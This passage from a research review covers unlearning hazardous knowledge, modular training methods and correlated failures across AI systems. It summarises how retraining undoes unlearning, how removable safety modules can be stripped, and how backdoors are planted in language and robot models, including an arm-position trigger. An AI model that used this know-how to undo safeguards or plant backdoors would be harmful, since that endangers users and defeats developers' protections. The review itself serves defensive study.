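Others have reached similar conclusions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study that found unlearning about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained models after nine kinds of unlearning. This raised scores on the biology questions from between 20 and 34 percent to about 60 percent or more in all nine cases.

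### Why the knowledge returns

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's activations on a topic vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which nearly all texts on the topic share. Unlearning makes its largest changes along these directions. Retraining on any part of the topic pushes the activations back along the same directions, so it also restores facts that the retraining data doesn't mention.

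In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is approximately

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If c σ_k² T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95 percent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 percent.

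The researchers therefore removed the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, so that the changes would go into minor ones. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). It works best with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant directions from the gradients. The table gives percent accuracy on the cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MLP Breaking is another unlearning objective, which pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original directions.

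| Method | Hazardous questions after unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

This is a large improvement in two years. RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12 points, and retraining reversed nearly all of its effect. The best combination lowered that score by less than half a point, and after retraining the model still scored only about seven points above chance on the removed skill. MCU did little without CIR. When the researchers added it to RMU alone, accuracy on the removed skill after retraining was 53.9 percent. The table covers only one model and one kind of retraining, and a method that resists one kind may fail against another.

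*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar improvement on the biology questions. With a standard unlearning method, accuracy rose from 26 to 63 percent after retraining. A version designed to resist retraining reached 36 percent.

Some defences try to make retraining slow instead of removing more knowledge. Rosati and colleagues built one that leaves the model's outputs unchanged but forces any further training to take tiny, ineffective steps. They also proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of these defences, including their own, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. These defences could still prevent accidents, such as a customer restoring a removed skill while fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose. But they would probably also hinder ordinary fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to release a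 model's weights.

### Distillation after unlearning

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that developers can erase a skill. The researchers first showed why suppression is hard to detect. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they then taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, which showed that its weights had kept something its outputs no longer revealed.

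By contrast, a new network with random starting weights that was trained to imitate the English-only model was about as slow to learn Korean as that model. The researchers got similar results when they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction.

A developer usually has no model that never learned the unwanted skill, but can instead suppress the skill in an existing model with an ordinary unlearning method and then distil that model into a new network. The new network learns only from the old model's outputs, so it picks up the skills the old model still displays and mostly misses the suppressed one. Backdoors with artificial triggers did not survive distillation in image classifiers for much the same reason.

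Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. With α at 0, nothing changes. Larger values of α destroy more of the hidden skill but also require more training to recover everything else.

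At its strongest, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed for that training. Developers had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering would require checking all of it. For a model that cost $100 million to train, removing one skill could therefore cost $60 million to $80 million, and a developer who removed another skill a year later might have to pay again. The extra cost is much lower if the developer already planned to distil the model into a smaller one, as many do to reduce running costs.

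These figures come from small models built for the experiment. The researchers also tried a mild version of the method with the hazardous questions on a public two-billion-parameter model. It made the hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's general knowledge score fell by almost five points, and the overall trade-off was no better than with some other methods. The distillation used only 0.015 percent as much data as the model's original training, and the researchers expect more training to help. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of removal works on a robot model.

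### What counts as one skill

All these methods need examples of what to remove and what to keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, point out that many requests belong in both groups. Their example is a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, could also be used as a weapon. A model that has forgotten the toxin may be unable to answer a reasonable medical question.

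To test for such overlap, Hu and colleagues joined a question that an unlearned model should fail to one that it should still answer. One model gave a roughly correct account of Euler's theorem when asked only about that, but not when the prompt also asked about a virus. Across five methods for removing hazardous knowledge, answers to the harmless question overlapped with the original model's answers three to six times less when a hazardous question came first. This probably overstates the damage, because the original model's own answers may also change when it has to answer two questions at once, and Hu and colleagues do not report by how much.

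A second test avoids this problem by replacing one of the wrong answers in four-choice general-knowledge questions with a term from the hazardous texts. The correct answers stayed the same, and one of the questions was about abstract algebra. Accuracy still fell from 61 to 50 percent for the model trained with RMU, while the other methods were almost unaffected. RMU had made the model less accurate when certain words appeared, whatever the subject.

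One skill can also depend on another that does not depend on it. Li, Sun and Weng tested an older method that deletes the neurons most important to a skill. It could remove mathematics and leave programming intact, but when they used it to remove programming and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only 0.01 percent of their neurons. Some neurons that respond to program code also respond to numbers, so the two skills probably both need some of the same parts.

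Languages overlapped unevenly too. One of the researchers' own methods, which shifts the activity of individual neurons, could suppress English, Spanish or Hindi without much effect on the other languages, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic significantly impaired at least one other. Key Space Detection separated most of the languages better because it only has to recognise when the model is using a skill, which is easier than removing the skill from a network that uses the same neurons for something else.

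Robot skills are likely to overlap even more. Putting a bowl on a plate and putting a cup on a shelf both require finding an object, grasping it, carrying it and letting go. If an owner wants the robot to stop handling knives, someone has to decide whether it should still handle scissors, or take a spoon from a drawer full of knives. Users can record these decisions as examples in VLA-Forget's boundary set, but only for the cases they think of.

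Giving each skill its own service does not make the boundaries between skills any more natural. An owner who switches off a biology service loses both its medical and its hazardous knowledge, and a chemistry service may have learned some of the same facts. Deleting one service's weights can't change the other models' weights, so the owner can be certain there are no side effects inside those models. Any task that relied on the deleted service's output will still fail.

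## Training methods that give skills separate parameters

Unlearning starts with a trained network, whose skills overlap in unplanned ways. A developer can instead decide before training which parameters each skill may use, and delete those parameters if the skill must be removed. If this works, one network could have some of the isolation of separate services at a lower cost.

### Gradient routing

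Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network each training example can change. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the gradient by a mask before each update:

θ′ = θ − η (m_i ⊙ ∇L_i(θ)).

The mask m_i has a 1 for every weight that example i may change and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the gradient entry by entry. If the gradient is (3, −2) and the mask is (0, 1), only the second weight changes. The mask affects only learning, so the model still uses all its weights to produce an output.

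The researchers tried this on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to continue stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add new neurons to several layers.
2. Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected words in the forest stories, slow down, stop or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
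3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the other stories to repair any damage.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data removed the model's ability on them in the way that was hardest to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

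Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to what they call absorption. Once the labelled forest stories have produced useful neurons in the removable region, those neurons also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. Absorption makes removal more thorough, but the removable skill may not have the boundary the developer intended.

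A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, gave less clear-cut results. The researchers routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, probably because the rest of the network depended on them. A little fine-tuning reversed most of the increase on ordinary text. After the model was also retrained on two biology texts, its loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology texts, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

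The experiment closest to robotics was a game on a five-by-five grid, in which an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. Labelled episodes updated only the expert for the square the agent reached. With 5 percent of the squares labelled, the diamond expert alone performed about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed a stricter version. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, so the model learned to work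 without them. They trained the whole network normally on the remaining articles.

After training, they deleted the reserved parameters and measured what the model had lost, expressing each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means ordinary training could have reached the same performance with 38 percent less computation.

The penalty from masking was 99 percent on biology, slightly more than the 95 and 96 percent from two kinds of data filtering. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the penalty was 38 percent from masking, 7 percent from a filter that removed only biology articles, and 67 percent from one that also removed articles on those subjects. On everything else, the penalty from masking was 5 or 6 percent. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on these remaining subjects because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them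 further on those subjects.

The removal was also hard to reverse by retraining. A model that had lost its biology knowledge through RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, regained it in 50 steps. The masked model needed 350, as many as the model trained with the broader filter.

To test how well the method tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. They then deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish. The remaining model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage into the shared parameters was equivalent to 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. Filtering the training data by the same labels would have left in all the unlabelled text. Larger models leaked less, but the largest tested had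 only 64 million parameters.

The main drawback is that the removable skill may be poor even before anyone removes it. The Wikipedia model had an 85 percent penalty on biology before the deletion, because so few parameters could learn from the biology articles. Reserving more units and letting the biology articles update some shared parameters reduced this to 30 percent, and the penalty after deletion was still 88 percent. For an owner who wants every skill to work until one has to be removed, this drawback probably matters more than the small loss in performance on other subjects.

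### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several skills at once. Its method, GRAM, gives a language model a large core that is always active and one small module for each removable subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

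Training on a virology text always updates the virology module, and half the time it also updates the core. The core therefore still learns from the removable data, but the module learns most of what is specific to virology.

The result closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, with a fifth of the total training computation. One training run with four modules also allows 16 combinations of skills. When half of the data had no labels, a model with a subject removed was as good at that subject as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. This figure can't realistically reach zero, because a model that knows ordinary English can predict much of a virology paper.

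Roland and colleagues also tried adapters, small additions to the layers of a finished model, which they trained on top of a core that had not been trained on the four subjects. With complete labels, the adapters did about as well as GRAM. But performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once, which did not happen with GRAM's modules. The findings held in models of up to five billion parameters. The researchers don't know whether the separation persists after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which nearly every deployed model goes through.

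### FlexOlmo

In GRAM, one developer has all the data, whereas *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each data owner train an expert without sharing data. The research institute Ai2 first trained a public model with seven billion parameters. Each owner then takes a copy and adds a second feed-forward block, or expert, to every layer. The owner trains only this expert and a short list of numbers, r_i, that determines when the model uses it. The attention layers and the public expert stay frozen, so experts trained separately all learn to work with the same base.

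To combine the experts, the developers put them side by side. For a token with activations x, a layer's output is

y = Σ p_i M_i(x),

where M_i is expert i, p_i is its weight, and the sum runs over the four experts with the highest scores r_i · x. Removing an expert means deleting M_i and r_i, with no further training. The data behind it has then gone completely, since it never influenced any other parameter.

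The skill may remain after its expert is removed, though. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. Removing all seven experts would leave the public model, so its scores show how much of each skill would remain.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
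| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |

The base model could write news nearly as well as the full model, although the developers had excluded news articles from its training data. Removing the mathematics expert should cause a much larger loss, because none of the other experts scored above 14 on mathematics by itself. Any flaw in the public model would remain in every combination.

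Training the experts separately gave a slightly lower average score than joint training on the same data, but used about half the computation. A four-expert version averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for the joint model. A joint model trained with the same computation as the four-expert version, on half the data, averaged 46.3. Running several experts for each token takes more computation. A three-expert version needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model of the base's size.

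Skills are harder to isolate in the later stages of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to add experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety to a finished chatbot, and found that freezing the shared layers made the experts much worse. So they let each expert's training change some or all of these layers, then averaged the results. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for complete retraining. The largest gap was in programming, where it scored 49.9 compared with 59.6.

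Averaging puts about a quarter of each expert's changes into layers that all four experts use, so deleting an expert no longer removes everything the model learned from its data. Modules also make it easy to remove experts that should stay. Adding the safety expert raised the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, but anyone with the weights could remove that expert.

These methods require data sorted by subject. *EMO* (2026) instead restricts all the tokens in a document to one pool of experts, so groups of experts specialise without labels. The model's owner presumably then has to find out which group has the skill to be removed.

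### Exact retraining and data filtering

An older method, SISA, guarantees the removal of any training example (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning*, 2019). It splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved just before that example was added.

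With S shards and R saved stages per shard, handling one deletion can be up to (R + 1)S / 2 times as fast as retraining everything. For 20 shards and 50 stages, that is 510 times. The gain is much smaller when requests arrive together and affect many shards. For eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, retraining was 4.6 times as fast, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, retraining was only 1.4 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting every model from the same pretrained model reduced the loss to about two points, but retraining a shard would not remove any flaws inherited from that pretrained model.

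SISA separates training examples between models, but every model still learns every task, so skills don't get their own parameters. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove a whole category from an image classifier. SISA combines its models by voting, which is hard to extend to outputs other than labels, and *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) needed new ways of combining the models for most of its applications. Averaging the outputs may not work either, because if one robot model steers left around a cup and another steers right, the average may hit the cup.

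The most direct approach is to keep unwanted material out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training computation and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

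The models still lacked the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. But they could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user, and a developer who wants another version has to train again from the start. It may work less well for physical skills, because a robot that has never seen a knife could still learn from spoons how to pick one up.

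### Robot policies with an adapter for each skill

Robot developers have begun to give skills their own parameters too, mainly to improve performance. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the runner-up in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks. The system has separate adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing, which its developers trained on pieces of demonstrations from many tasks. While the robot works, one component predicts the skill, and a router switches to the adapter for it.

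*Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts ten skill adapters in every layer of the network that generates movements. A router chooses one adapter for each arm and keeps it for the next 50 actions, so one wrong choice affects all of them. The camera encoder and the language model have no skill adapters, and training changes the shared weights and the adapters together. Bad demonstrations of one skill could therefore alter weights that all ten skills use.

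Other designs separate skills less. In *MAST-VLA* (2026), a skill label only makes some experts more likely to be used, and seven skills share six experts, two of which are active for each token. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) divides its adapters into short-term and long-term ones, so that a robot can learn new skills without losing old ones. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) uses experts in combination by design, which improved results by 1.8 percent on LIBERO and 9.3 percent on RoboTwin. Deleting one expert from such a model would probably damage several skills.

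| Method | What stays shared | What the owner can remove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Everything outside the chosen neurons | The skill routed to those neurons | Worse performance on other text |
| Selective gradient masking | Everything outside the reserved heads and units | One subject | 5–6% of compute on other subjects, and a weak skill before removal |
| GRAM | A core that also learns from the removable data | Any combination of modules | Up to 10% more active parameters in the feed-forward layers |
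| FlexOlmo | Attention layers and public expert | Any expert, with all its data | 3.7 points against joint training on the same data, and more compute in use |
| Separately trained chatbot experts | Averaged attention layers and a router | Any expert, but not its effect on shared layers | 1.4 points against full retraining |
| SISA | Nothing, unless the models start from a pretrained one | Any training example | Several models to run, and up to 19 points of accuracy |
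| Data filtering | The whole network | Nothing after training | Under 1% of compute, but a new training run for each version |
| Adapters in the two-armed robot | Camera encoder, language model and base action network | One skill's adapter, but not its effect on shared weights | Skill labels for the demonstrations |

### Removable does not mean contained

Deleting a module shows what the model can do without it. It does not test containment, which requires the other skills to keep working while a faulty module is still installed. The main experiments on gradient routing, selective gradient masking, GRAM and FlexOlmo measured removal and performance, and none of them planted a backdoor in one part to see whether it affected the others. Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly excluded poisoning. The tests of the two-armed robot policy did not include wrong instructions or skill labels.

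The designs suggest that faults in shared components would spread across skills. In the two-armed policy, all ten adapters use the output of the same camera encoder, so an adversarial patch could disturb every skill. The adapters would also be downstream of a BadVLA or INFUSE backdoor.

Separating parameters is more promising against poisoned data that targets a single skill. If an attacker's examples are labelled "biology", selective gradient masking lets them change only the parameters reserved for biology. But an attacker may be able to choose the label, and a poisoned example labelled as general text could change the whole network. Absorption would help only if the example resembled biology closely enough. Shilov and colleagues tested labels that were missing or wrong by accident, not labels chosen by an attacker.

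FlexOlmo has a stronger barrier, because an owner's data can't change anyone else's expert. But the owner also supplies r_i, the numbers that determine when the model uses the expert. A malicious owner could try to make these numbers large enough that the model selects the expert for most tokens, including those from other subjects. SISA's random shards might offer some protection. If an attacker contributed 250 poisoned documents, each of 20 models would train on about 12, and 100 were too few to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models. The attacker could respond by contributing 20 times as many documents.

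Dividing a network into experts doesn't by itself keep backdoors out. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes an attack that puts a backdoor in a chosen group of experts. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), Lin, Ye and colleagues studied image classifiers that learn tasks in sequence, with a new expert for each task on top of a shared, frozen network. They point out that freezing the old experts, which prevents later training from overwriting their skills, can also preserve any backdoor in them. Their experiments don't settle whether a backdoor stays in its own expert, because the attacker can poison the data for every task.

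A fairly simple way to test this directly on a robot would be to poison only the picking demonstrations, then show the robot the trigger while it places, opens and closes things, first with the picking adapter installed and then without it. If the other skills failed only with the adapter installed, the fault would be in the adapter, and deleting it would fix the problem. If they failed both with and without the adapter, the poison would have reached the shared weights.

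## How independently do separately built systems fail?

A fault can spread through the shared parts of even a modular network. An owner could avoid this by giving every task a completely separate system, much like the AI services that Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

### Drexler's case for separate services

Drexler's main worry was an AI system that pursues its own goals, but several of his arguments also concern fault isolation. In section 3.6, he expects services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to run on "substantially distinct computational systems", each of which can call on narrower services. He argues in section 12.7 that developers can test such components one at a time and reuse the ones that work well, and in section 12.8 that independent systems can check one another by making competing proposals, reviewing designs and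 staging attacks. In section 17.3, he warns that a system trained end to end might have no separable components to test.

His proposal combines several kinds of separation, and each can fail in its own way:

| What is separate | Fault it should contain | How the fault could still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned or badly recorded examples | Two services train on the same dataset |
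| Weights | A backdoor, or a side effect of training | Both services start from one pretrained model |
| Testing | A weakness that good average results would hide | All the tests leave out the same circumstances |
| Replacement | A bad update | Both services get their updates from one supplier |
| Shutdown | Any fault, once someone notices it | Other services need the output |

Drexler's own design includes some of this sharing. He suggests reusing components such as vision, motion planning and language understanding, and if ten robot services use the same vision component, an adversarial patch that fools it could harm all ten. In section 21.7, he expects the boundaries between areas of expertise to be soft, so that a module for translating chemistry textbooks could draw on models trained on mathematics. In section 16, he favours pooling the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars and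 sending every car the same upgrade. Developers would test the upgrade first, but any fault they missed would reach the whole fleet. He recommends all this to make services better and cheaper, not to isolate faults.

Drexler also doubted that training a single system on radically different tasks would have a compelling advantage. Developers of general language models have since found that it does. This counts against his forecast more than his safety argument, since a company could still build its services separately if the isolation were worth giving up that advantage.

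### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic test of whether separately built programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran each version on a million more random tests and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

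Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Pairs varied widely around this average. One Virginia version failed 323 of a million tests, and one Irvine version failed all of the same 323. The Irvine version failed only 936 tests in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share 0.3 failures. The least reliable versions from the two universities failed together only 52 times, and 22 shared failures would be expected if they were independent.

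Some programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but forgot one of these cases. One version failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the second failed only when the first did. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

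Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of voting among separately written programs, and some of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the programs were small, that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that UCLA's own experiments had turned out differently. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had never tested independence. Their critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make most versions fail on the same input, which is enough to make the vote fail. Knight and Leveson also argued that the long specification in the latest UCLA study had prescribed much of the design, leaving the programmers less room to differ.

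Their strongest reply was a replication led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program using a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group that analysed the failures included one of the critics, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

Separate versions were still useful. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07 to 0.004 percent in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and from 0.6 to 0.02 percent in NASA's. But if failures had been independent, voting would have cut the rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment to about 0.0001 percent. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

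Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability the most critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that separately built versions fail independently. American aviation regulators expect critical systems on airliners to fail at most about once in a billion hours, and testing one system for that long would take 114,000 years.

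People have recently begun experimenting again with writing many versions of a program because language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If the same model writes every version, the versions may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Separate systems for different tasks

All 27 programs did the same task, whereas most of Drexler's services would do different ones, so the services' ordinary failures would probably be much more independent. Eckhardt and Lee attributed joint failures to inputs that are hard for every program, but a robot that folds shirts never has to translate a difficult sentence. The remaining causes of joint failure are circumstances that affect both services, such as a power cut, and subtasks that both perform. For example, any service that has to check whether three points lie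 on a line could contain the students' geometry mistake.

Knight and Leveson's result applies much more directly to services that check one another's work. A reviewer must answer the same question as the system it reviews, so if both tend to make the same mistakes, the review catches fewer errors than it would if they failed independently. Drexler recognised that independent checks require diverse systems. His proposal therefore depends on separation both between services that do different tasks and between services that check each other. Good isolation between a translator and a laundry robot doesn't show that two translators would catch each other's errors.

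Some engineers have used separately written programs to detect errors rather than to vote on an output. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if the outputs differed too much for too long. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs disagreed. This works as long as the programs rarely make the same mistake at the same time and the system has a safe state to fall back on, which a robot holding a cup of hot coffee may not have.

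### Wrong answers that language models share

Language models from different companies are the closest modern equivalent to separately written programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
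|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column is easy to exceed because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The differences between pairs are more informative. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points.

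On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so 74 percent of the time. A company that buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects. Part of this effect may be harmless, though. Good models mostly fail on questions with an especially plausible wrong answer, and sometimes the answer key is wrong and the models are right.

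Buyers also can't always tell from a model's name what it has in common with other models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection.

Shared errors can also lead many companies to reject the same person. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview, but when each employer ranked applicants with a randomly picked language model, the figure was about 20 percent. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because competent employers should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026)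 studies the same problem mathematically and finds that, in some cases, training more models with the same algorithm and data does little to prevent them all from failing the same person, and that reducing this risk requires new data. Services with separate weights may therefore have little independence if their training data is the same.

### Voting, alarms and the choice of baseline

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3 percent, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent.

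The last figure suggests using the models as the Gothenburg railway used its programs. If a lawyer reviewed every question on which the 15 models disagreed, at most 1.6 percent of questions could get a wrong answer without warning. The lawyer might have a lot to review, but the models' errors differ enough for disagreement to serve as a warning, even though they are too similar for a vote to be reliable.

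Copies of one model provide even less diversity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes ten agents that ran on the same model and made forecasts. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.68. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. A market of all ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent of a single agent.

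Separately built models can have correlations as high as this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Three forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this definition, because the outcomes are the same for all of them. The reported correlations therefore reflect some unpredictability in the world as well as any bias the models share.

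*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we expected, and the answer can change drastically once we account for some questions being harder than others. This matters if we want to attribute the agreement to the models' common training, though less if we only want a reliable backup, because a backup that fails on the same question is no help, whether the cause is similar training or a hard question.

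Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail less alike. They compared the writing of 38 models using a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

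Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. Their distance is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. It would be lower if the texts shared more patterns, because the compressor could reuse patterns from the first text to encode the second. The researchers then adjusted the distances for how often the models used each character.

They tested the models on ten other benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect. Their definition of chance allows for tempting wrong answers but not for questions that are hard for every model, so some of the remaining correlation is probably due to shared difficulty. The relationship between differences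 in writing and shared wrong answers was also fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning. Still, a buyer could easily use writing similarity to compare possible backups without knowing how their developers trained them.

### A backdoor in small robot models

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that small, specialised robot models were about as easy to attack as generalists. The attack's trigger is the position of the robot's arm at the start of a task, which a dishonest maintenance technician could set without adding any object to the scene. In the poisoned demonstrations, the arm starts in that position and makes the opposite of every correct movement.

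They poisoned 10 percent of the training data for five real-world tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg into a hole. They tried this on three VLAs and two smaller models, ACT and Diffusion Policy. The table gives averages over the five tasks, in percent.

| Model | Success, no backdoor | Success with backdoor, normal start | Failure with backdoor, trigger start |
|---|---|---|---|
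| ACT | 82.6 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 88.1 | 87.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolVLA | 91.3 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| π0 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 91.8 | 94.2 |

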